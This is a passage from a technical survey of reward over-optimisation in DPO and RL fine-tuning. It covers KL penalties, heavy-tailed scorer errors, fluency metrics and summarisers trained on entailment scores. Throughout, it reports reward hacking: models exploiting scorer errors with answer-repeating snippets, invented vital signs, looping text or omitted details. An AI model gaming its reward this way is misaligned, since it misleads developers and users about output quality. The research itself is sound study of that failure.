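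The smallest models declined most. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected outputs instead of an ever-growing one. Its models declined less, and the largest showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. The usual training statistics were also poor predictors of it. For DPO, accuracy at ranking held-out pairs had almost no relation to the win rate. Even a fall in the chosen outputs' probability was ambiguous, because quality at first improved as that probability fell.

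The results show that training on a fixed dataset doesn't prevent over-optimisation, but GPT-4's overall preferences don't show whether the later summaries were less fluent or worse in some other way. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) traces over-optimisation partly to the preference pairs, which come from the reference model. Direct alignment algorithms restrain the trained model only weakly once its outputs look quite different from those pairs.

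### Rare outputs and thin data

Preference data can also mislead by chance. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) studied outputs that appear in very few pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the worse of two outputs 27% of the time when their true rewards differ by one point. These errors average out over many comparisons, but a rare output may have only one. Training can then greatly raise the probability of a poor output that won its only comparison, or badly degrade an already good model because a good output lost.

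Rashidinejad and Tian proved that both failures can happen with just three possible outputs and rewards between 0 and 1. In their example of the first, the data cover the best output well, yet DPO has at least about a 10% chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best achievable reward. Collecting more data in the same way or changing β does not remove that risk. In their example of the second, DPO starts from the best model and loses more than 0.1 in reward. They also showed that such failures can occur while the trained model stays close to the reference model.

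These proofs concern random labels, but a fixed scorer gives the same pair the same label every time. The sampling of candidates is still random. Where the scorer is wrong, its label is wrong every time instead of 27% of the time, so collecting more of its labels cannot help.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) consider a scorer that scores ordinary outputs correctly but consistently overrates a few rare ones. Such a scorer looks accurate in testing. If the snippet above deserved 0.10 instead of 0.95, its error would add less than 0.001 to the scorer's mean squared error on the reference model's outputs. A developer who checked 100 of those outputs by hand would have a 90% chance of not seeing the snippet.

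They tested this on trivia questions where a user had stated a wrong answer and the scorer rewarded agreement with the user. The model started out wrong on 3.1% of the questions. They computed the optimum directly from the formula, at the equivalent of β = 0.25, and it was wrong on 37.7%. Correcting the scorer with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were right and so didn't show where the scorer was wrong. When they drew the labelled answers from a distribution that favoured answers the scorer overrated, 256 labels cut the error to 2.1%.

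Their second experiment used DPO with a scorer that rated how complete a model's clinical notes were, and its criteria rewarded recorded vital signs. The researchers had a stronger model revise the criteria after seeing eight notes with reference ratings. When those eight were ordinary notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% over 128 training updates. When they chose the eight to expose the scorer's errors, the share fell to 1.0%. The invented readings made the notes inaccurate, though the notes may still have read well. But answer-repeating snippets could pass a developer's checks in the same way.

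### Does the KL penalty protect fluency?

The formula for the optimum shows how strongly the penalty guards against garbled text. Suppose a garbled string scores 0.95, like the snippet, but has a reference probability of one in a trillion. Equal scores mean equal multipliers, so at any β the string stays a billion times less likely than the snippet. The risk of garbled output depends on the combined probability of a great many such strings, but a good language model keeps that low too. When both kinds of text fool the scorer, the penalty therefore steers training towards the fluent kind. This fits Pham and colleagues' finding that answers still shrank under a KL penalty.

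Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used a search algorithm to find token sequences that a reward model overrated. The sequences were so improbable that using the best one for 1% of outputs would have increased KL by 13.35 units and average reward by less than 0.03. Raising the snippet's share from 0.1% to 1% of outputs adds about 0.014 units of KL, about a thousandth as much.

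The main result of their paper is that the penalty can fail completely if the scorer's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an overrating falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. Suppose the chance that the reference model's output gets a reward above t is 1/t³. A model could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which adds at least 10 to the average reward and increases the KL divergence by about 0.15. It could instead raise the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000. This also adds at least 10 to the average reward, but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.0003. By exploiting ever more extreme errors, a model can raise its average reward without limit while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its typical output stays the same. With light tails, extreme rewards are too improbable for this to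 work.

An entailment probability cannot exceed 1 and its logarithm cannot exceed 0, so neither has a heavy upper tail. Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward as a way to prevent this failure. The theorem matters more for reward models with no upper limit, though they found mostly light tails in the two they tested. For unbounded rewards, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that replacing KL with Rényi divergence limits the influence of extreme scores.

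However, a bounded score does not guarantee good text, as the three-output example shows. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result for light tails also requires the scorer's errors to be unrelated to true quality. The answer-repeating snippet shows that entailment scores do not meet this condition.

Tests on trained models support a limited role for the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small models on school mathematics with another small model as the judge. Without a penalty, one model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. These runs produced outputs full of excess brackets and invented HTML tags, roughly the equivalent of broken language in a mathematics answer. With a KL penalty, accuracy reached 55.5%. Their own method, which penalises steep changes in reward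 as the model's parameters change, reached 67.8%. It is based on the theory that scorers are less accurate where the reward has sharp peaks.

The KL penalty can also limit improvement when the reward is sound. In the same study, a smaller model trained with a rule-based check of its answers reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent language models were trained without the penalty on such tasks. On coding tasks, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a stronger KL penalty suppressed reward hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the penalty limits how much a model changes in any direction. In the three-output example, β = 0.5 holds the snippet to 0.4% of outputs, but it also leaves the fluent explanation at 92.8%, barely above the 90%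 before training.

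## Measuring fluency separately from the training score

An entailment score can't show whether training has damaged a model's prose, so developers have to measure fluency separately. All the common fluency measures miss some problems, and some give very high scores to text that nobody would want to read.

### Perplexity

*Perplexity* measures how badly a separate language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

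> exp( −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})] )

Each p is the probability that the separate model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Garbled text contains improbable tokens, so its perplexity is high.

Text that gets stuck in a loop can have a good perplexity score. Suppose the first five tokens of a text each have a probability of 0.1, and the text then repeats itself for fifteen tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. The average negative logarithm is (5 × 2.303 + 15 × 0.105) / 20, or 0.655, which gives a perplexity of about 1.9. A text of the same length that keeps adding new material, with a probability of 0.1 for every token, has a much worse perplexity of 10. If the loop continued until the text was 100 tokens long, its perplexity would fall to 1.24.

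The high probabilities in this example are realistic. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that language models assign a sentence a higher probability the more often it has already appeared. Even one earlier occurrence raised the probability in over 90% of cases. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe documents, describes the same feedback.

Franca and Tong (2026) showed in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that meaningless text can have low perplexity. Their generator involves no training and repeats the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency, starting with ", the. to of and a in". Under the language model GPT-2 Large, its output had a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for human text from the corpus and 20.7 for a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters. They also proved that a generator gets the lowest possible perplexity by always outputting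 the one sequence that is most probable under the separate model used to measure it. A sharp rise in perplexity is still a useful warning, but a fall doesn't prove that the writing has improved.

Length and copying distort perplexity too. The first tokens of a text are hard to predict without context, so a model that learns to write shorter answers may get a higher perplexity with no loss of grammar. Giving the separate model the prompt as context reduces this effect. But if the prompt contains the source passage, copied sentences become very easy to predict, so copying looks like fluency. The separate model should also differ from the reference model used in training, because the KL penalty already rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

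### Repetition and diversity

An easy and common way to detect loops is to calculate the share of four-word sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one. The one-line answer about ATP has eleven different words, so it scores zero. Written three times in a row, it contains 30 four-word sequences, of which 11 are distinct and 19 are repeats, so it scores 63%.

Repetition scores depend on text length. *RangeSWA* (2026) gives texts shorter than four words a score of zero, so the most clipped answers get a perfect score. Long texts reuse more phrases by chance, so *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) averages repetition over windows of 128 tokens. However, windows of that length would not detect the repetition in Franca and Tong's list, which repeats only every 400 tokens. Counting exact phrases also fails to detect a point made five times in different words, and it penalises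 a biology explanation for using the same technical term throughout.

*Token entropy* measures how evenly a text uses different tokens. It is −Σ f log f, where f is each token's share of the text. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) measured web texts and found that the middle half had entropies between 5.37 and 5.55. Repetitive text scores lower, but random symbols can score as high as good prose. *UNIFUSION* (2026) shows both failures in its model comparison. One model had an entropy of 5.01 and a perplexity of 60, and its sample had collapsed into repetition. Another had an entropy of 5.51, within the middle range of the web texts, but a perplexity of 494, and its sample looked like noise.

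Using the two measures together detects both of those models but not the list of common tokens, whose entropy of 5.93 is higher than that of human text.

An answer's word entropy also can't exceed the logarithm of its length in words. When the answers in Pham and colleagues' study shrank from 74 words to 14, the highest possible entropy fell from 4.3 to 2.6. A developer who compared entropies before and after training would see a large apparent loss of diversity even if no short answer repeated a word.

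All these measures score one output at a time. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that averaging such scores never penalises a model for repeating the same outputs. A model can get the best combination of perplexity and entropy by alternating between two fluent, varied documents. On the paper's measure of diversity across eight outputs, such a model could score at most 3.3 out of 10, whereas the real models scored between 6 and 9. Similarly, a model trained on an entailment reward could open every explanation with the same stock sentence, and only a comparison across outputs would reveal it.

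### Grammar classifiers

An acceptability classifier estimates the probability that a sentence is grammatical. It is usually trained on CoLA, about 10,000 example sentences from the linguistics literature, each labelled as acceptable English or not. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* uses a RoBERTa model trained on CoLA as a proxy for grammaticality. Many CoLA labels depend on word order, so this kind of classifier should be much more sensitive to scrambled words than one trained on entailment.

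A classifier trained on CoLA has learned nothing about how sentences fit together, because CoLA consists of short, single sentences. If a model writes the ATP sentence three times, each copy is grammatical, so the repetition may not lower the score. Long or technical sentences, formulas and lists are also unlike the training examples, so their scores may be unreliable. Scoring each sentence separately and reporting the share that fail makes more sense than giving the classifier a whole explanation.

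### Comparison with human text

MAUVE compares a large set of model outputs with a large set of human texts. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, a clustering step groups similar texts, and the score reflects how similarly the two sets are spread over the groups. A score of 1 means the sets look the same. MAUVE does identify the list of common tokens as unlike human text. The list scored 0.004 in Franca and Tong's tests, while the trained model scored 0.896.

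MAUVE can't score a single output, and it is sensitive to any systematic difference between the sets of model and human texts it compares. If training makes answers shorter or changes their usual topics, the score may fall even if every sentence is fluent. MAUVE also uses the human texts as the ideal, so a model trained on student explanations would get a good score for reproducing the students' mistakes.

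A low MAUVE score can occur because the model writes things that people don't, such as broken language, or because it leaves out some of the things they do write, as when its answers cover a narrow range. Franca and Tong propose a measure that separates these two causes by compression. They fit one compressor to human text and another to model text, then count the extra bits each needs to encode the other set.

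Other measures compare each output with a human-written reference for the same prompt. BLEU, from machine translation, counts how many of the output's word sequences occur in the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, from summarisation, mainly measures how much of the reference the output covers. BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, which gives some credit for synonyms.

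Metrics that compare an answer's wording with a reference, such as ROUGE, measure fluency only indirectly. A well-written answer that takes a different approach from the reference will score badly. The simplest version of ROUGE counts single words, so it gives a scrambled sentence the same score as the original. Counting longer sequences helps with word order, but it also rewards copying from the source whenever the reference borrows the source's wording.

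### Language models as judges

A large language model can read a whole answer and follow an instruction to rate only its fluency. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff's study of biased judging, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), used pairs of correct answers in which one was deliberately less clear and coherent. Five judges from 2026 picked the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time. Subtler damage would be harder to detect than these differences, which were often glaring. One of the less clear answers, for example, has "an elongated duration of ambulation" where the other refers to a longer walk.

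The best-known weakness of these judges is *length bias*, a preference for longer answers regardless of content. It matters here because training on a single score often changes answer length a great deal. Recent evidence suggests that the bias varies widely between models and that some now prefer shorter answers.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one was a version of the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length. An unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

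| Judge | Length bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the two negative values could easily be chance. Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly favoured answers with headings and lists over the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators preferred the formatted version only slightly more often than not.

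Lukassen and colleagues padded answers with redundant phrases and told the judges to ignore length. When they padded the worse answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 16 more verdicts in 100 than chance would explain, while the five judges from 2026 changed at most 3. But when the researchers padded the better answer, those five changed between 10 and 19, because they marked it down. Some of this may be fair, since padding makes an answer less clear. If a model learned to write shorter answers without any change in fluency, older judges would tend to penalise it and the newest ones might reward it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that some still strongly favour wordy answers.

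A developer can test a judge on pairs of answers where the better one is known. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A result near zero means little length bias.

### Length-controlled comparison

Another approach is to correct for length afterwards, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

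Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

> P(model wins) = σ( model term + c × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term )

The function σ is the same as in the DPO loss, and the coefficient c measures how much the judge's verdicts depend on length. The instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Suppose c is 1, the other two terms are zero, and a model's answers are always one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. Its raw win rate is σ(−0.76), or 32%, and its corrected win rate is 50%.

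With the correction, the same change in instructions moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and a ranking based on human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction works less well for models whose answers have become both short and bad. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were already good and about as long as the baseline's. The truncated set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Limiting the size of c brought it down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. Training a model on an entailment score may accidentally produce much the same pattern. Length can also be a real advantage. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an analysis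 that found longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

### Human ratings

Human readers can say directly whether they understood a text. In SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgments of summaries, raters judged comprehensibility, repetition and grammar separately from whether the article supports the summary. A single overall rating would mix fluency with other qualities.

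Even a comprehensibility rating misses a lot. The one-line ATP answer, for example, is perfectly comprehensible. A rater who has just read the source can also often guess what a broken summary was meant to say, so it is better to show raters the summary before the source.

The main obstacle is the number of ratings needed. If 1% of a model's outputs are garbled, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. A developer would need ratings of roughly 2,300 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. Automatic measures can help by flagging suspicious outputs for people to read, as long as people also read a random sample.

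### Why the training scorer can't be the evidence

Evaluating the trained model with the scorer used in training is circular. Training favours text that this scorer rates highly, including text it overrates, so a higher score shows only that training raised the score. In the three-output example, the average score rose from 0.28 to 0.95 as the fluent explanation disappeared.

The usual remedy is a *held-out scorer*, one not used in training. It removes the advantage a model gets from errors peculiar to the training scorer, but two classifiers trained on the same data are likely to share many errors. A second scorer for the same property also doesn't measure fluency, so a held-out entailment classifier would still give a repeated answer the maximum score.

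*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the problem spreads in machine translation. The paper uses the term *metric interference* for using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. In one experiment, a model produced 20 candidate translations of each sentence, and the researchers used a metric to choose the candidate that agreed best with the others. The table shows English-to-Chinese results. COMET and BLEURT are trained neural networks, while chrF and BLEU count overlapping characters and words.

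| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output, no metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Selection by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Selection by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Each neural metric's score rose clearly when that metric made the selections, while both overlap metrics fell by several points. A gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Scores on several held-out neural metrics also rose when COMET made the selections, so a developer who checked only those would have seen no problem.

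Human ratings from a 2024 translation competition support the suspicion, although the overlap metrics could have been wrong instead, since they penalise good translations that use different words. In that competition, a system that selected its output with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but human raters disagreed with that ranking. The same problem occurred with language-model judges. Selecting Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2 raised the Prometheus 2 rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

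Pombal and colleagues tried to correct COMET's scores by predicting them from other metrics, using a system that COMET had not influenced. The corrected scores matched human rankings of systems with an accuracy of 0.8278, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. Among the best systems, accuracy rose slightly more, from 0.678 to 0.685. Their experiments covered choosing outputs and filtering training data, but not preference optimisation. The effects were weaker for filtering than for choosing outputs, so the size of the distortion after DPO or GRPO is uncertain.

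Reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, and Gehrmann argues that the two fields should share methods much more than they do. But he opposes merging them, citing Goodhart's law. His tests show why a second language-model judge is a weak check on the first. He asked several language models whether articles supported their summaries, and their answers matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. Two of the strongest models agreed with each other in 89% of cases, whereas human raters agreed with one another in only 73%. The models were probably relying on similar features of the text, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

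A better check for a model trained on an entailment score would combine a different test of factual support with a fluency measure not used in training. If the developer later adds that fluency measure to the reward, it is no longer independent and has to be replaced.

### Showing the trade-off

A developer can nearly always trade fluency for a higher score, or the reverse, so results from one trained model are weak evidence about the training method. A plot of score against fluency for several models, either trained at different penalty strengths or saved as checkpoints from one run, is more informative.

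Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured length separately from the training score in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained models with DPO at β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and plotted how often GPT-4 preferred the answers against their length. Lower β, which weakens the KL penalty, led to longer answers, eventually about twice the average length in the training data. In checkpoints from one run, answers had almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked there, while length and KL divergence kept rising. When the researchers added a length penalty, models trained at a low β wrote answers as short as those from β = 0.5 and won up to 20% more often. They needed the whole curve to compare win rates at equal length.

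The next table gives invented results for a model trained on an entailment score. The last row shows results for a new method that adds a fluency reward.

| Model | Entailment score | Rated fluent | Words | Copied words | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 97% | 74 | 35% | 1% |
| Entailment only, β = 0.5 | 0.42 | 97% | 70 | 38% | 1% |
| Entailment only, β = 0.1 | 0.61 | 95% | 48 | 52% | 2% |
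| Entailment only, β = 0.05 | 0.74 | 88% | 25 | 66% | 6% |
| Entailment only, β = 0.02 | 0.72 | 70% | 30 | 60% | 25% |
| Two rewards, β = 0.1 | 0.58 | 96% | 60 | 44% | 1% |

A model is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other model in the comparison is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If we compare only the first two columns of results, the model at β = 0.02 is not on the frontier, because the model at β = 0.05 has both a higher score and better fluency. The untrained model is not on it either, because the model at β = 0.5 has the same fluency and a higher score.

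The model with two rewards is on the frontier, but this is weak evidence for the new method. Its fluency is eight percentage points higher than that of the entailment-only model at β = 0.05, but a penalty a little stronger than β = 0.1 would probably have given the entailment-only model a score near 0.58 and fluency between 95% and 97%. With 500 rated outputs per model, a difference of one percentage point would be well within the noise. A single model gives only one point on the frontier, and more are needed to compare what each method can achieve at the same score. Even then, the frontier covers only models that somebody has trained, and a better method could move it. The other columns show where the fluency losses come from. The entailment-only model mostly shortens and copies at β = 0.05, and has started to loop at β = 0.02.

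Sampling settings can also move the points. *Temperature* controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens. Pynadath and colleagues found that small changes in temperature reversed the ranking of three models on perplexity, although all the outputs had reasonable entropies. Lowering the entropy of a model's output by 0.3 per token cuts perplexity by 26% even if the output gets no closer to the reference text. Pynadath and colleagues recommend testing each model at a range of temperatures and comparing perplexities at equal entropy. They conclude that one model is closer to the reference distribution than another if it has lower perplexity at every entropy.

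That conclusion assumes that token entropy reflects the variety of a model's output. This may be reasonable for ordinary trained models, but it fails for Franca and Tong's list of common tokens, which always produces the same text. The list still scores better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model on both measures, with lower perplexity and higher entropy.

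## Summarisers trained on entailment alone

Entailment classifiers often accept scrambled text, but a summariser trained on their scores won't necessarily learn to produce it. In 2023, Roit and colleagues trained summarisers with an entailment score as the only reward, along with a KL penalty, and asked people to rate the summaries. The largest model's summaries stayed readable and became much more accurate. The smallest model's summaries shrank to half the length of the human-written ones.

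### The reward and the data

The training data came from XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC news articles. The opening sentence of each article serves as the reference summary, and the rest of the article is the source. Opening sentences often contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article, and earlier research had found that only about 20% of XSum's reference summaries follow from their sources. A model trained on these examples learns to add unsupported details, so there are many errors for an entailment reward to correct.

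The summarisers were versions of T5, a family of language models from Google, with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Roit and colleagues fine-tuned each one on XSum and used the result as both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference model. The total reward for a summary y was

> (1 − α) × log P(entailment) − α × log(p(y)/p₀(y))

The reward combines the classifier's score, given at the last token, with a KL penalty summed over the whole summary, and α sets the balance between them. Dividing by 1 − α gives the same objective as before, with β = α/(1 − α). The paper reports results for α = 0.1 (β ≈ 0.11) and α = 0.2 (β = 0.25).

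Because the reward is a logarithm, the optimum multiplies each summary's reference probability by a power of its entailment probability, the ninth at α = 0.1 and the fourth at α = 0.2. Suppose the reference model gives two summaries the same probability, but one has an entailment probability of 0.95 and the other 0.50. At the optimum, the better-supported summary is about 320 times as likely at α = 0.1 and about 13 times as likely at α = 0.2. The sampling temperature also differed (1.0 for the weaker penalty and 0.3 for the stronger one), so the penalty may not explain every difference between the two models.

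### The largest model

The table shows results for the 11-billion-parameter model. The last four rows give the percentage of human ratings that were positive.

| | Before reinforcement learning | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Comprehensible | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
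| Fully supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |

The rise in entailed summaries from 63.9% to 94.7% is partly circular, because the same classifier supplied the reward. But scores also rose from 41.1 to 54.8 on Q², a held-out scorer that generates questions from the summary and checks the answers against the article. Human ratings are better evidence than either automated score, and the share of ratings that a summary was fully supported (*attribution* in the paper) doubled.

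The fall in ROUGE-1 probably reflects little loss of quality. ROUGE-1 measures single-word overlap with the reference summaries, and the raters found only 23.6% of those fully supported. A model that stops inventing details will match such references less well.

The comprehensibility row is the relevant one for fluency, as it measures something close to fluency in the strict sense. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries and were told to answer "no" if any part was unclear, malformed, cut off or full of strange characters. The drop from 99.0% to 98.7% is a difference of one rating in 300.

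This result is strong evidence that a single entailment reward doesn't have to ruin fluency. Training pushed the score most of the way to its maximum without damaging fluency, even though the reward didn't measure grammar directly. The KL penalty is a likely reason, since garbled sentences are very improbable under the fine-tuned model.

The test would have missed some kinds of damage, though. XSum summaries are single sentences, which left little room for repetition or for incoherence between sentences. A stilted sentence can also be comprehensible, and 300 ratings are too few to detect a small rise in garbled output. Roit and colleagues only tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without a KL penalty.

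The summaries became 18% shorter under the weaker penalty. This seems to have been mostly an improvement, because many of the lost words were wrong or unimportant. Results on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, fit this explanation. The classifier already accepted 94.1% of the starting model's summaries there, and training raised this to 99.4% while shortening the summaries by only about one word.

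The large model didn't start copying either, unlike the model that Pham and colleagues trained to write longer answers. It used more of the article's vocabulary but didn't copy whole phrases. The share of its words that also appeared in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, while a measure similar to the average length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words.

### The smallest model

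Roit and colleagues then trained all three model sizes with the settings for α = 0.2. Entailment scores rose for every model. The two larger models hardly changed the length of their summaries, but the 220-million-parameter model shortened its summaries to half the length of the references, which the researchers describe as hacking the reward.

They offer two possible explanations. Larger models may generalise better, making it easier to satisfy the entailment reward and the KL penalty at once. Alternatively, the reference model may matter more, because a larger one may be better at detecting uninformative summaries and so give them a lower probability, which increases the penalty for writing them.

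The experiment can't separate these explanations because the trained model and the reference model were always the same size. A developer could test them by training the small model with the large one as its reference, and the large model with the small one as its reference. If the small model still collapsed with the large reference, the reference model's size would not be the main problem.

Other causes are possible. Before reinforcement learning, the classifier accepted 52.4% of the smallest model's summaries and 63.9% of the largest model's, so the smallest model had more to gain from leaving things out. All three sizes also used the same learning rate and other settings, which may not have suited the smallest.

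Models with 220 million parameters do not always collapse either. The small model in the paper's main results wrote summaries averaging 17.7 words, and the classifier accepted 79.9% of them. The paper reports that training at this size was unstable and that these results used a sampling temperature of 0.3. But it lists the same temperature for the collapsed run, so it is unclear why one run collapsed and the other did not.

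The collapse was in summary length, and a summary half as long can still be a good sentence. Human ratings of a small model that had not collapsed faintly suggest some fluency loss. Raters found 96.0% of its summaries comprehensible, compared with 99.3% for CLIFF, an earlier method for making summaries more accurate. The difference is about ten ratings in 300, and since three people rated each summary, a few bad sentences could account for it. The raters didn't judge the small model's summaries from before reinforcement learning, so there is no baseline. Roit and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of the 11-billion-parameter model on only the XSum examples that the classifier accepted, and it scored almost as low, at 96.3%, without any reinforcement learning.

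### What the model left out

Roit and colleagues tracked the large model's summaries of 200 articles during training at α = 0.2 to see how they became acceptable to the classifier. They selected 60 articles for which the classifier's verdict on the summary had flipped between two saved versions of the model. Most of these verdicts flipped only once, from not entailed to entailed.

In 27 of the 60 summaries, the model dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a cause. In 13, it replaced something specific with something broader, such as saying that two astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". It changed the main claim in 16 and swapped one person or thing for another in 8. Some summaries had more than one of these changes.

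The reward encourages such omissions, since leaving out a doubtful detail does not lower the entailment score. *CHI* (2026), a paper on evaluating summaries, describes the same weakness in MiniCheck, a newer checker that looks for a source sentence that entails each summary sentence. On a standard benchmark, MiniCheck gave 7 of 16 summarisation systems a perfect score, although summaries with perfect scores can still leave out important information.

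One early summary reported that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park. The later version said only that two people had been arrested after the boy's death, leaving out what they were suspected of, which a reader would want to know. This version could still pass all four of the questions put to the human raters, because it is grammatical, concise and about the main event. The raters were asked about the main idea and unnecessary details, but not about useful details that were missing, so the improved ratings don't rule out a loss of content.

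The 60 cases were also selected because the classifier changed its verdict on them, so they may not be typical of how training changed the other summaries. All five examples printed in the paper are well-formed sentences, which fits the comprehensibility ratings.

### The gap between the classifier and the raters

After training at α = 0.1, the classifier accepted 94.7% of summaries, but human raters judged them fully supported in only 56.6% of ratings. Reinforcement learning didn't create this gap, which was about as large beforehand (63.9% against 27.3%). Raters also had strict instructions to answer "no" for any slight deviation from the article.

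However, the remaining errors were much harder for the classifier to catch. Before training, it rejected 36.1% of summaries, while people judged the summary not fully supported in 72.7% of ratings. Even if every rejection was correct, the classifier caught at most about half of the problems people saw. After training, the figures were 5.3% and 43.4%, so it caught at most about an eighth. These estimates assume that the 100 rated summaries were typical. More training on the same reward would have done little to reduce the errors the classifier missed.

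Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries that a majority of raters had found unsupported. Of these, 28 had a small invented detail, usually a name, number, place or job title. Another 5 contradicted the article, and 5 contained major inventions. The sentences were readable but inaccurate. A better classifier could help with these errors, but not with the omissions.

### Later summarisers trained with DPO

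More recent studies have mostly used DPO. They found milder effects on length and content than the collapse seen in the small T5 model, and they report little about fluency.

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on preference pairs chosen for faithfulness alone from summaries by 13 existing models. Their scorer, a larger Llama 3 model, judged what share of a summary's sentences the source supported, which is much the same property as an entailment classifier would measure. The trained model's faithfulness rose from 0.864 to 0.942.

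Completeness, the share of the source's key facts that a summary covers, barely changed, from 0.583 to 0.577. Conciseness, the share of sentences that convey a key fact, rose from 0.450 to 0.686. The model seems to have dropped filler and kept the important content. When Song and colleagues selected pairs for conciseness instead, completeness fell by 0.090, so their test could detect lost content. They didn't measure fluency, arguing that large language models already excel at it. That was probably true of the model they started with, but it doesn't show that the model was still fluent after training.

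Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, come closest to repeating the 2023 experiment with DPO. In one set of runs, they labelled pairs using only a version of the entailment-based *SummaC* scorer. They evaluated the results with AlignScore, a held-out scorer for factual consistency. The table shows the AlignScore results when each pair consisted of a model's two most probable summaries.

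| Model | XSum, before | XSum, after | TL;DR, before | TL;DR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large (406 million parameters) | 61.9 | 79.7 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 | 54.1 | 89.6 | 95.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 86.5 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7 billion) | 82.5 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 85.6 |

BART, the oldest and smallest model, improved a lot, but the two newest gained almost nothing on XSum and got worse on TL;DR. Those two started with high scores, so their summaries had fewer obvious errors to correct, and the classifier's own mistakes probably made up more of the training signal. All four models improved on both datasets when Ye and colleagues added a second scorer, based on similarity to the source, and kept only the pairs on which both scorers agreed.

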